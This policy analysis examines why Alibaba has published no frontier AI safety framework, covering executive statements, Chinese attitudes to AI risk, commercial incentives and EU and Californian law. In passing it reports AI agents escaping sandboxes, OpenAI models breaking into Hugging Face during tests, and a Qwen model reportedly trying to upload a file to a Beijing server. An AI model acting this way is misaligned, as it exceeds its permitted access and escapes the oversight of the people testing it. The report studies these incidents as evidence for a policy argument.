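Alibaba's chief executive has made superintelligence a public goal, but he has not discussed its dangers in his main speeches. Others at the company have treated AI acting on its own as a real problem, so it would be inaccurate to say that Alibaba as a whole simply doesn't believe in these risks. There is even less evidence that suspicion of American rivals shaped its decision not to publish a framework.

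### Eddie Wu on superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted his keynote at the company's annual technology conference to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans and can improve itself. According to Afra's ChinaTalk guest column *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, which includes the full speech, no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea before. Wu said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most mental tasks, now looked inevitable and would be only the beginning.

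He described three stages in which AI first learns from the human knowledge on the internet, then assists people by using tools and writing code, and finally surpasses them. To reach the last stage, it would need raw data from the physical world and the ability to teach itself. It would build the systems for its own retraining and upgrade its own architecture, and an early superintelligence would emerge from millions of small adjustments.

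Wu expected this to bring cures for diseases, new materials and perhaps interstellar travel. He did not mention any risk or explain how people would check a system that keeps rewriting itself, although OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as a severe risk. He outlined the same path to superintelligence at a conference in Wuzhen that November (zhangxinyue, 2025).

A year later Alibaba presented self-improvement as an achievement. Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles of designing training methods, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors in a month of fully automated work, according to a company press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Alibaba said this had raised the model's Artificial Analysis score from 40 to 45. It did not specify which score, and the model had received 58 on the main index in August. Alibaba also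 gave no comparison with what a team of engineers would have gained in the same month.

The result is therefore weak evidence of runaway progress. But a developer with a framework like OpenAI's would have had to ask whether the model was approaching a threshold for self-improvement.

In his 2026 keynote, Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work. He closed with "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. That claim is true only if people can still direct the machines, which Western frameworks treat as uncertain. Yicai reported no remarks from him about risk.

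Wu gave this speech while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other American AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. Wu said Alibaba was "mobilizing every resource" to meet demand, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). The company plans a model with five to ten trillion parameters, two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke at the same conference about turning technical breakthroughs into value. In June, he had told an audience in Paris that Alibaba was investing across the whole AI industry rather than concentrating on one part of it, according to *'We're all in'* (Ye, 2026).

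Speeches like these are a poor guide to private beliefs. Wu was addressing customers and investors. ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, thought that he sounded sincere but that the rise in Alibaba's share price probably explained more. Chinese executives also have political reasons for caution. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant was abruptly cancelled. Afra writes that many founders have since feared saying the wrong thing in public.

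Still, Wu predicted superintelligence. This makes him an exception to the impression jacquesthibs (2026) gives in *Trump on superintelligence*, that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba's leaders evidently do not think AI will stay too weak to be dangerous, but their public statements do not connect its great power with danger.

### Alibaba's specialists on risk

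The most informative statement came from Fu Hongyu, who leads the research group of Alibaba's technology ethics committee and directs the AI governance centre at the company's research institute. He spoke to reporters in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, and the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) published an account.

Fu compared governance to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car. He wanted developers to build security into every stage, from data through training to deployment, and to consider public feedback. The comparison fits Alibaba's published approach well, because a seat belt protects passengers without slowing the car. A framework with halting conditions would sometimes require the developer to stop.

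Fu described the Chinese system as "agile governance", in which regulators set clear red lines for companies and standards bodies quickly adopt the industry's best practices. In a Western framework, the company sets its own red lines and publishes them. Fu was describing Chinese policy, not explaining why Alibaba lacks a framework, but his account suggests that someone in his position might see setting red lines as the regulator's job.

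Fu also discussed OpenAI's models, which had recently searched for software flaws on their own during a test. He accepted that they had acted outside their sandbox and said this exposed an imbalance between cyberattack and defence. He proposed strengthening the defenders, partly by using AI to protect infrastructure, and thought Chinese open-source models were promising for this.

OpenAI later responded by restricting its own tests and training, while Fu saw the same kind of behaviour as a reason to use open models more widely. Better defences would help against human or AI attackers, but they do not help a developer judge when its own model has become too dangerous to release. The newspaper's account does not mention ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated agent that had left its sandbox.

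ROME's developers went further than Fu by publishing the incident and working to prevent a repeat. They would have had little reason to do this if they thought such risks were imaginary.

Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's development until he left in March 2026, has written more about capability. In an essay summarised by TMTPost, a Chinese technology publication, he argued that the field was moving from models that reason for longer to models that think in order to act. Such a model decides when to act, chooses its tools and revises its plan after a failure. Lin expected developers with better training environments to gain the advantage. The essay is about training methods, so we can infer little from it about whether he worries about catastrophe. However, the ability to act through tools also made ROME's behaviour possible.

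### Where China's worried experts work

Some people in China worry about catastrophic AI risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The concern gained standing in 2023, when Chinese figures took part in the first AI safety summit, in Britain, and signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

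In February 2025 some of China's most prominent AI experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The founders include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Experts like these have access to the government. But Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China abroad, and they saw few signs that it tested models at home.

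Its members are universities, state-backed research centres and institutes under the industry ministry, and none is a commercial developer. In the United States, some of the people most worried about AI run companies that build it, so Anthropic's leaders could turn their concern into company policy in 2023. Chinese experts who want thresholds have to persuade a company or a regulator to adopt them. This difference in who has the power to write a framework is the strongest part of the cultural explanation.

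Many Chinese researchers also expect a different path to powerful AI than Americans do. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that they tend to imagine AGI developing gradually, through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion in which software improves itself. Someone who expects gradual change might reasonably see less need to set limits years in advance. Wu's emphasis on real-world data fits Qian's description, but the 33 automated cycles on Qwen3.8-Max are an example of software improving software.

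Published writing is an imperfect guide to how common these views are in China, because some people never write about the subject and others avoid writing anything a censor might remove. The views of professors and officials also don't establish what the people who decide when to release Qwen think.

### Official opinion

Chinese officials sound dismissive or alarmed depending on the question. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Yet after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and political security, publicly warned about AI escaping its tests. In a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the ministry stressed that the event was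 real and told readers that their phones and computers might be next.

On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, raised the possibility that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

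An official can believe that AI might escape control and still reject an American proposal to slow down. Lee, who works at an American think tank focused on competition with China, argues that Chinese debate is mainly about control and speed. The party wants rapid adoption, but also wants to keep its command over information and social order. She points to a September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

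The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company that promises *anquan* could mean a firewall, a politically acceptable answer or a model that stays under human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. It is therefore hard to tell from Alibaba's stated principle of "safety and reliability" whether the company has catastrophic risks in mind.

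Priorities also matter more than beliefs in a company's daily work. Lee writes that Chinese developers are usually more worried about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which can immediately endanger their business. An Alibaba executive could believe that a future model might help someone make a pathogen and still assign most safety staff to content, because a regulator will check it before the next launch.

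Confidence in the state may reduce the sense of urgency further. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining those responsible. That could work for a model on Alibaba's own servers, but it would not work for a downloaded copy of Qwen running in another country.

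### Distrust of American warnings

Many Chinese technologists distrust the American companies that talk most about catastrophe. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, a ChinaTalk article by Irene Zhang (2026), describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in September 2026. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Online comments overwhelmingly supported the post, and some called the warnings of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, alarmist.

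Liu did, however, fear a future in which a few companies control the best models and everyone else has only weak ones. He described himself as trapped in an arms race, because other companies would build the same technology if he stopped. His remedy was to give everyone cheap, open access to the most advanced AI. Someone with these beliefs could object on principle to a framework that allowed developers to keep their best models closed.

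Others suspect the motives behind the warnings. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has doubted those of American laboratories. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei has argued for both caution about AI and restrictions on chip exports to China. But Irene Zhang thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincere many Americans are in their beliefs about safety.

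The people in these examples objected to slowdowns, export controls and concentrated power, and none of them was discussing frontier safety frameworks. A framework that Alibaba wrote for itself would give Anthropic no control over Qwen, although American politicians could still quote the framework's test results against Chinese models.

The timing also weakens this explanation. According to Irene Zhang, Chinese technologists believed until recently that they and their American counterparts had the same aspirations. If so, their present anger cannot explain why Alibaba published no framework in 2024 or 2025.

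Chinese companies also became more open about severe risks in the weeks after Liu's post. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that includes independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek, Liu's employer, commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Distrust of Anthropic evidently did not stop DeepSeek from testing for a danger Anthropic warns about.

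Suspicion could still affect how Chinese companies receive foreign proposals. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a serious problem that China should help solve, and that AI safety too must look like a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. If so, Alibaba would be more likely to adopt Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds than a framework openly modelled on Anthropic's.

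### Which explanation fits Alibaba

Wu's speeches suggest disbelief in these risks more than other evidence from Alibaba does, but the only sign of disbelief is that he doesn't mention the risks. Fu's interview and the ROME paper are evidence that some people at Alibaba accept that AI can act dangerously on its own. Neither Fu nor the ROME team is known to have said that Qwen could cause mass deaths, so it is unclear how far their concern extends.

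Suspicion of American rivals is the explanation with the least evidence. Alibaba is not known to have described frameworks as a foreign tool, and it signed a Chinese pledge whose wording closely follows the Seoul commitments. The angriest comments came from a DeepSeek researcher and anonymous internet users.

The evidence best supports the view that Alibaba accepts some of these risks and deals with them through technical controls, stronger cyber defence and obedience to regulators. It would be too generous to call these measures the equivalent of a framework, because none of them is known to set a capability level at which Alibaba would hold back a model.

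A lab can also believe in a danger and leave the work on it to others. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories are more serious about AGI than most people think. He said they see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Alibaba could copy a published training method this way, but it could not rely on another lab's test results, because a finding about Claude does not show what Qwen can do.

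Culture explains which companies invented safety frameworks better than it explains which ones adopted them. All twelve companies with frameworks in METR's December 2025 count had signed the Seoul commitments. They include Amazon, Nvidia and Naver, large commercial groups that are much more like Alibaba than like Anthropic. Their executives did not all have to share Anthropic's fears to publish a framework, because they had publicly promised one and governments were watching. Alibaba could likewise publish one without Wu becoming more worried about superintelligence.

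## What would Alibaba gain or lose by publishing one?

Alibaba may have no framework because it expects to lose more than it would gain by publishing one. It has never published such a comparison, so this explanation is also an inference. But many of the relevant facts are public, and they suggest that testing would cost Alibaba little, while admitting to a dangerous capability could bring political trouble. The benefits look modest because a framework would not address the accusations that most damage the company abroad.

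| Possible cost or benefit | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: slower releases | Alibaba released the weights of at least three Qwen3.8 models in August 2026 | Tests would have delayed some of them |
| Cost: money and computing power | Chip components cost more, and Alibaba is spending more cash than it brings in | Tests would take resources from training and customers |
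| Cost: a standard for critics to use | Critics have held OpenAI to its own framework | Alibaba wants to avoid this |
| Cost: restrictions from Beijing | Officials have discussed limiting foreign access to top models | An alarming test result would make limits more likely |
| Cost: restrictions from Washington | The Pentagon listed Alibaba as a Chinese military company | US officials would use the result against Qwen |
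| Benefit: foreign business customers | Cloud revenue from outside customers is growing fast | Some customers would prefer a supplier with a framework |
| Benefit: government contracts | The Pentagon cannot sign new contracts with Alibaba | Other governments might value a framework |
| Benefit: an answer to US allegations | Alibaba denies military ties and has sued | A framework would restore some trust |

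### How Alibaba earns money from Qwen

Developers pay Alibaba for each token a hosted Qwen model processes, and companies subscribe to office software built on Qwen. Alibaba also runs a consumer app that offers help in more than 20 areas, such as shopping and travel, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026).

Most of the money comes through the cloud business. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, cloud revenue rose 53% from a year earlier to 61.0 billion yuan ($9.1 billion), and adjusted profit was 8.8 billion yuan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, about 29% of cloud revenue. That figure covers computing power as well as model services, so Qwen's own share is unknown. Alibaba told investors that AI-related products were also the main source of growth among outside cloud customers (Telecompaper, *Alibaba revenue jumps 10%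 in September quarter on AI cloud growth*).

The unit that builds Qwen and runs its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, and that loss was more than the whole cloud business earned. Alibaba attributed the growing loss to spending on AI development and the cost of running the Qwen app. Qwen therefore makes commercial sense mainly if it brings customers to the cloud, where Wu wants more than $100 billion a year in revenue from outside customers by 2030.

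Open weights bring Alibaba revenue indirectly, because people try a Qwen model for free and build on it, and some later rent Alibaba's servers or pay for the hosted version. By 2025 developers had made more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, according to DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a commentary on Alibaba's AI leadership. But any cloud provider can host a downloaded model and keep the revenue. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max limits this by requiring large hosting businesses to negotiate separate terms.

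Capability thresholds would interfere with open releases far more than with hosted ones. If a hosted model crossed a threshold, Alibaba could monitor its users more closely, restrict the riskiest functions and keep selling access. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, it would have to weaken the model, find safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, or withhold the weights.

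Keeping the weights of its largest models closed might increase Alibaba's revenue, since users would have to buy access. But if Alibaba also closed its smaller models, a person who wants to run Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop, perhaps to keep data private, may choose another company's open model instead of paying for a hosted one. A framework would therefore threaten Alibaba's popularity with developers more than its current income.

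### Closed, open and closed again

Alibaba released smaller Qwen models openly but kept the weights of its Max models closed from the start of the line in January 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in The Batch, describes Qwen3.7-Max as closed. Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max, publishing its weights in August 2026.

Competition probably explains the exception. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that Moonshot and Z.ai had traded the lead among open-weight models while Alibaba's best models were closed. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot making Kimi K3 available. In November, it returned to its usual practice for the Max line by keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max closed.

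Alibaba is not known to have given safety as the reason for any of these decisions. When it launched Qwen4-Max, it presented its data filtering and safety training as features of the model, and its launch post did not mention opening the model's weights, according to 박 (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*.

If danger were the reason for closing Qwen4-Max, Alibaba would also need to explain why the smaller models it plans to open-source are safe to release. They may be too weak to cause the same harm, but the company has not said so.

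One possible explanation is commercial. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than it charged for Qwen3.8-Max at launch. A rival that could host the same weights might charge even less, because it would not have paid to train the model.

Chinese officials may also have pressured Alibaba, as they had been discussing foreign access to advanced models since June. But Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max through a service priced in dollars, so it does not appear to be keeping the model from foreign customers.

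### Time, money and blame

Alibaba releases models quickly. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B and, on the 26th, the cheaper Qwen3.8-Flash (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026)). Twelve days after Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which scored two points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. If Alibaba had delayed its launch by two weeks for tests, its new flagship would have scored lower than a model already on sale.

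Alibaba could start testing before a model is otherwise ready, though. It showed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference before launching it, and opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max five days before the full launch. Its testers could have worked during those periods or earlier. Alibaba could also test the strongest model of each generation thoroughly and give the weaker ones simpler checks, as long as it checked whether any of them were unusually good at a dangerous skill.

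Nobody has published an estimate of what the tests would cost Alibaba. Running 10,000 tasks, each at ten times Qwen3.8-Max's average of $1.13 on the Artificial Analysis index, would cost roughly $113,000. Studies with human volunteers, specialists and laboratories would cost far more. But even $10 million would be only 0.13% of the $7.5 billion that Alibaba spent on capital investment in the September quarter (陈, 2026, *阿里最新财报*).

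A shortage of chips is a better argument than a shortage of money. Alibaba's free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan, partly because it was adding computing capacity as chip components became more expensive. 饶 reported that Wu told analysts changing rules on exports of computing power had made supply uncertain, and that Alibaba might lower its long-term construction targets. A processor running safety tests cannot train a model or serve a customer at the same time. But 10,000 test tasks are a tiny load for a company that runs a consumer app, and qualified testers are probably harder to find than processors.

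A published framework would also give critics something to quote, as OpenAI's did over Astra. Alibaba is listed in New York, so if it broke a published promise, American shareholders might claim that it had misled them. These risks are more a reason to word a framework cautiously than to have none. Cohere's policy commits it to very little, and several Western companies have softened their pledges.

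### The danger of admitting a dangerous capability

Since June 2026, Chinese officials have held talks with Alibaba and other developers about limiting foreign access to advanced models, including models not yet released. Three people told Reuters about the meetings (Potkin, 2026, *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). The officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, and American models such as Mythos had added to their concern (The Straits Times, 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*).

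The discussions covered open and closed models. Officials also considered treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Any restrictions might apply only to future models, or never take effect, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report.

If Alibaba published a threshold for cyberattack capability and then announced that a new Qwen model had crossed it, Chinese officials could conclude that the model was too valuable or too dangerous to let foreigners use. American officials could cite the announcement as a reason to keep Qwen out of the United States. OpenAI faces some of this risk too, but it does not need permission from two rival governments to serve its main markets.

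Of all the drawbacks of publishing, this one gives Alibaba the clearest reason not to publish. But no evidence shows that it influenced the company, and it may not have mattered much. Alibaba had no framework in 2024 or 2025 either, before these talks began. Not publishing also hides little about a model with open weights, because American and Chinese officials can download it and test it themselves.

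Moonshot and Tencent have accepted some of the risk by releasing models with public results on dangerous capabilities. Neither company announced that its model had crossed a red line, so their releases do not show how either government would react to such an announcement.

A company can have a framework and still avoid such an announcement by reporting the full results to regulators and telling the public only which safeguards it has applied. Outsiders would learn less, but they would at least know the rule in advance.

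### What Alibaba might gain

Publishing a framework would most plausibly help Alibaba sell to foreign businesses. Its cloud revenue from customers outside the company, both Chinese and foreign, grew by 64% in the September quarter. A bank or hospital that buys an AI service has to justify the choice to its risk managers, and a framework would give them something to assess. No public evidence shows how many customers ask Alibaba for a framework, or whether it has lost a contract for lack of one.

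A framework would also not address some customers' main worries. In October 2026, Cohere said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, Stan reported. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in the accusation. A company worried about its data would want an explanation of that event and an independent inspection, and would have little use for a framework's thresholds for biological weapons.

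Alibaba has even less to gain from government contracts, at least in the United States. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The list, which Congress asked for, covers companies that the Chinese military or security forces control directly and those that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's defence industry. It had 188 entries by June, according to the Associated Press report *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). From 30 June, the Pentagon could not sign new contracts with the listed companies or the subsidiaries they control, and the companies face limits on hiring American lobbyists (Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision*).

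The listing is an official US government allegation that no court had upheld when Alibaba sued later that month. Alibaba argued that the designation has "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process. A spokesperson said Alibaba was neither a Chinese military company nor part of any "military-civil fusion strategy", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users (Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026)). As of 24 June, the listing stood and the case had just begun, so this may have changed.

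Publishing a frontier safety framework would not rebut this allegation, which is about Alibaba's relationship with the Chinese military, not what Qwen can do. A company could follow an excellent framework and still sell to an army. To address the allegation directly, Alibaba would have to disclose more about its owners and military customers, or let independent auditors examine them.

Publishing a framework could still benefit Alibaba indirectly if it included test results that outsiders could verify. Alibaba told the court that it was losing supporters in the United States and depends on the trust of its American partners, Tang reported. Verifiable results would give those partners one claim by Alibaba that they did not have to take on faith. Promises without such results would probably do little, because people who suspect Alibaba of hiding military ties have no reason to believe its account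 of its own tests.

### Who at Alibaba could write one

A framework needs an owner with the power to delay a release. Alibaba's Technology Ethics Committee could draft the text, but it has no stated authority over Qwen. The group's security team could run some of the tests. The head of Qwen could change the release schedule but also has the strongest interest in keeping to it.

The people in charge of Qwen changed several times in 2026:

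- **March:** Lin Junyang left after a disagreement about splitting up the model team, according to DoNews' *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (2026). Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, took over temporarily.
- **April:** Alibaba set up a group technology committee under Wu and made Zhou the group's chief AI architect.
- **June:** Alibaba merged two AI units into a division called Token Foundry, which reports directly to Wu. It made Zhou chief scientist and asked him to start a research institute (TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请* (2026)).
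- **September:** Liu Dayiheng, who had led the first stage of Qwen's training, became head of its language models. Two employees confirmed the appointment to The Information, in *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*, and the agenda for Alibaba's annual conference listed Liu in the role, as DoNews reported.

Two other reported departures appear to be false. Alibaba denied that Zhou Jingren had left, and he spoke at a conference in September as chief scientist. On 27 November the Qwen team also denied that Zhou Hao, who leads post-training, had left, and said it would sue the publisher of the rumour (TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026)). Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so his departure could have affected safety work.

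This turnover may have made it unclear who should reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute sent it on 20 April, less than two months after Lin left and 12 days after Alibaba created the technology committee. But the turnover cannot explain why Alibaba published no framework in 2024 or 2025, when Qwen's leadership was more stable.

They also make the lack of a framework harder to excuse in late 2026. Wu now directly controls the division that builds Qwen and chairs the technology committee, so he could have a framework written and enforce it without negotiating between departments. He also answers to investors for cloud growth. A framework could restrain him only if someone else, such as a board committee, could block a release he wanted.

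### Deliberate choice or neglect

Alibaba signed a pledge modelled closely on the Seoul commitments, so if it simply neglected to write a framework, that is more likely because the task was a low priority than because the company was unaware of it. Nobody was required to write one, and the people who could have were busy releasing models.

If Alibaba deliberately chose not to publish a framework, the decision probably left records, such as a rejected draft, legal advice against publishing thresholds, or a declined invitation to Seoul. The summit's organisers could say whether they approached Alibaba. Lin, who has since founded a start-up, may know whether anyone at Alibaba proposed a framework.

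Alibaba's future disclosures could also help show whether it decided against publishing a framework to manage political risk or simply neglected to write one. If it regularly published reassuring results but left out tests on which its models looked dangerous, that would suggest a decision. An internal threshold that staff used but could not publish would be stronger evidence of one. If Alibaba had no such tests and no one assigned to them, and then produced a framework soon after a large customer asked for one, neglect would be the better explanation.

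## Do European or American laws oblige Alibaba to publish one?

No European or American law appears to oblige Alibaba to publish a framework yet. The European Union's AI Act very likely requires Alibaba to assess and reduce severe risks from its largest Qwen models, but the company can comply without publishing a framework. California requires large developers to publish one, but only if they have trained a model using more computing power than Qwen's flagship models seem to have used.

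Both laws set their main threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European law and 10²⁶ in California's.

### How much compute Qwen's training took

Alibaba is not known to have published the training compute of Qwen3.8-Max or Qwen4-Max, so outsiders have to estimate it. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

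A model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more, because the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.

Only active parameters count because these models use a small share of their parameters for each token. Radar Digital reported that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates 71 billion at a time, 25% fewer than Qwen3.8-Max. That puts Qwen3.8-Max at about 95 billion. Using all 2.4 trillion in the formula would give a result about 25 times too high for Qwen3.8-Max and wrongly place it far above both thresholds.

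The table assumes that all three newer models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3 in 2025. It also assumes that Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Compute with 36 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 18 trillion | 175 trillion |
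| Qwen4-Max | 71 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 23 trillion | 235 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 62 trillion | 617 trillion |

On these figures, both flagships exceed the European threshold and are well below the Californian one. The European result is less certain for Qwen4-Max, which would fall below 10²⁵ if Alibaba had trained it on 22 trillion tokens. But developers rarely train a new flagship on much less data than its predecessors.

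The formula also leaves out the compute used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts those stages along with the original training run. To reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after an original run of 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3.8-Max would have needed almost four times as much compute in its later stages as in that run. This is possible, since developers have been using more compute for reinforcement learning, but there is no sign that Alibaba used that much. If Alibaba built Qwen4-Max by training Qwen3.8-Max further, the estimates for the two models would add up to 3.6 × 10²⁵, still well below the threshold.

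### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and mitigate the risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

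Article 52 of the Act lets a developer contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Alibaba could point out that Qwen4-Max was 15 points behind October's leader on the Artificial Analysis index. But it would have to make that case to the Commission, which could reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

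None of this obliges a developer to publish a framework. The nearest thing to an obligation is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework and submitting it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

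Alibaba was not among the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. Neither were DeepSeek, Z.ai or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Signing the Code does not reliably show whether a company has published a framework. Mistral signed but had published none by June 2026, while Meta had published one without signing.

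Signing mainly changes how the Commission checks a company. For signatories, it concentrates on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Alibaba, a non-signatory, has to show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced the risks, which would be hard without something like an internal framework. It may have sent the Commission such a document in confidence, but there is no evidence that it has.

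It is also not publicly known whether Alibaba has notified the Commission about any Qwen model or appointed a representative in the EU. The Act requires foreign developers to appoint one before they put a model with systemic risk on the European market. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have a representative.

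Some reports that Chinese developers have not signed Europe's code concern a different document, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and not capability thresholds. About 190 organisations had signed that document by early August, none of them a Chinese model developer, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张, 2026), a commentary for Internet Law Review.

### Open weights under the AI Act

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk, so it would not excuse Alibaba from assessing the dangers of Qwen3.8-Max. It also doesn't apply to Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed.

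Qwen3.8-Max might not qualify as open source anyway, because Alibaba's licence requires some large hosting businesses to get a separate licence. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said a licence does not count as free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

张 treats every advanced Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters as carrying systemic risk, but the Act's presumption depends on training compute, not parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. Qwen3.8-27B is below that threshold by the estimate above, so the systemic-risk duties do not apply to it unless the Commission designates it. Yet because it runs on an ordinary computer, it may have given poorly equipped attackers more new help than Qwen3.8-Max did, which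 a threshold based on training compute does not take into account.

### Weights that other companies host

The Act can apply to Alibaba even though the company is based in Hangzhou. It covers developers outside the EU if they supply the European market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Alibaba clearly does. Siemens, for example, has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen into software for managing industrial products, 张 reports.

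Publishing weights can also count as supplying the market, even if the download is free. If a German company downloads Qwen3.8-Max and offers it to customers from its own servers, Alibaba is still the model's provider and must assess systemic risk, although it has no contract with those customers and cannot see what they do.

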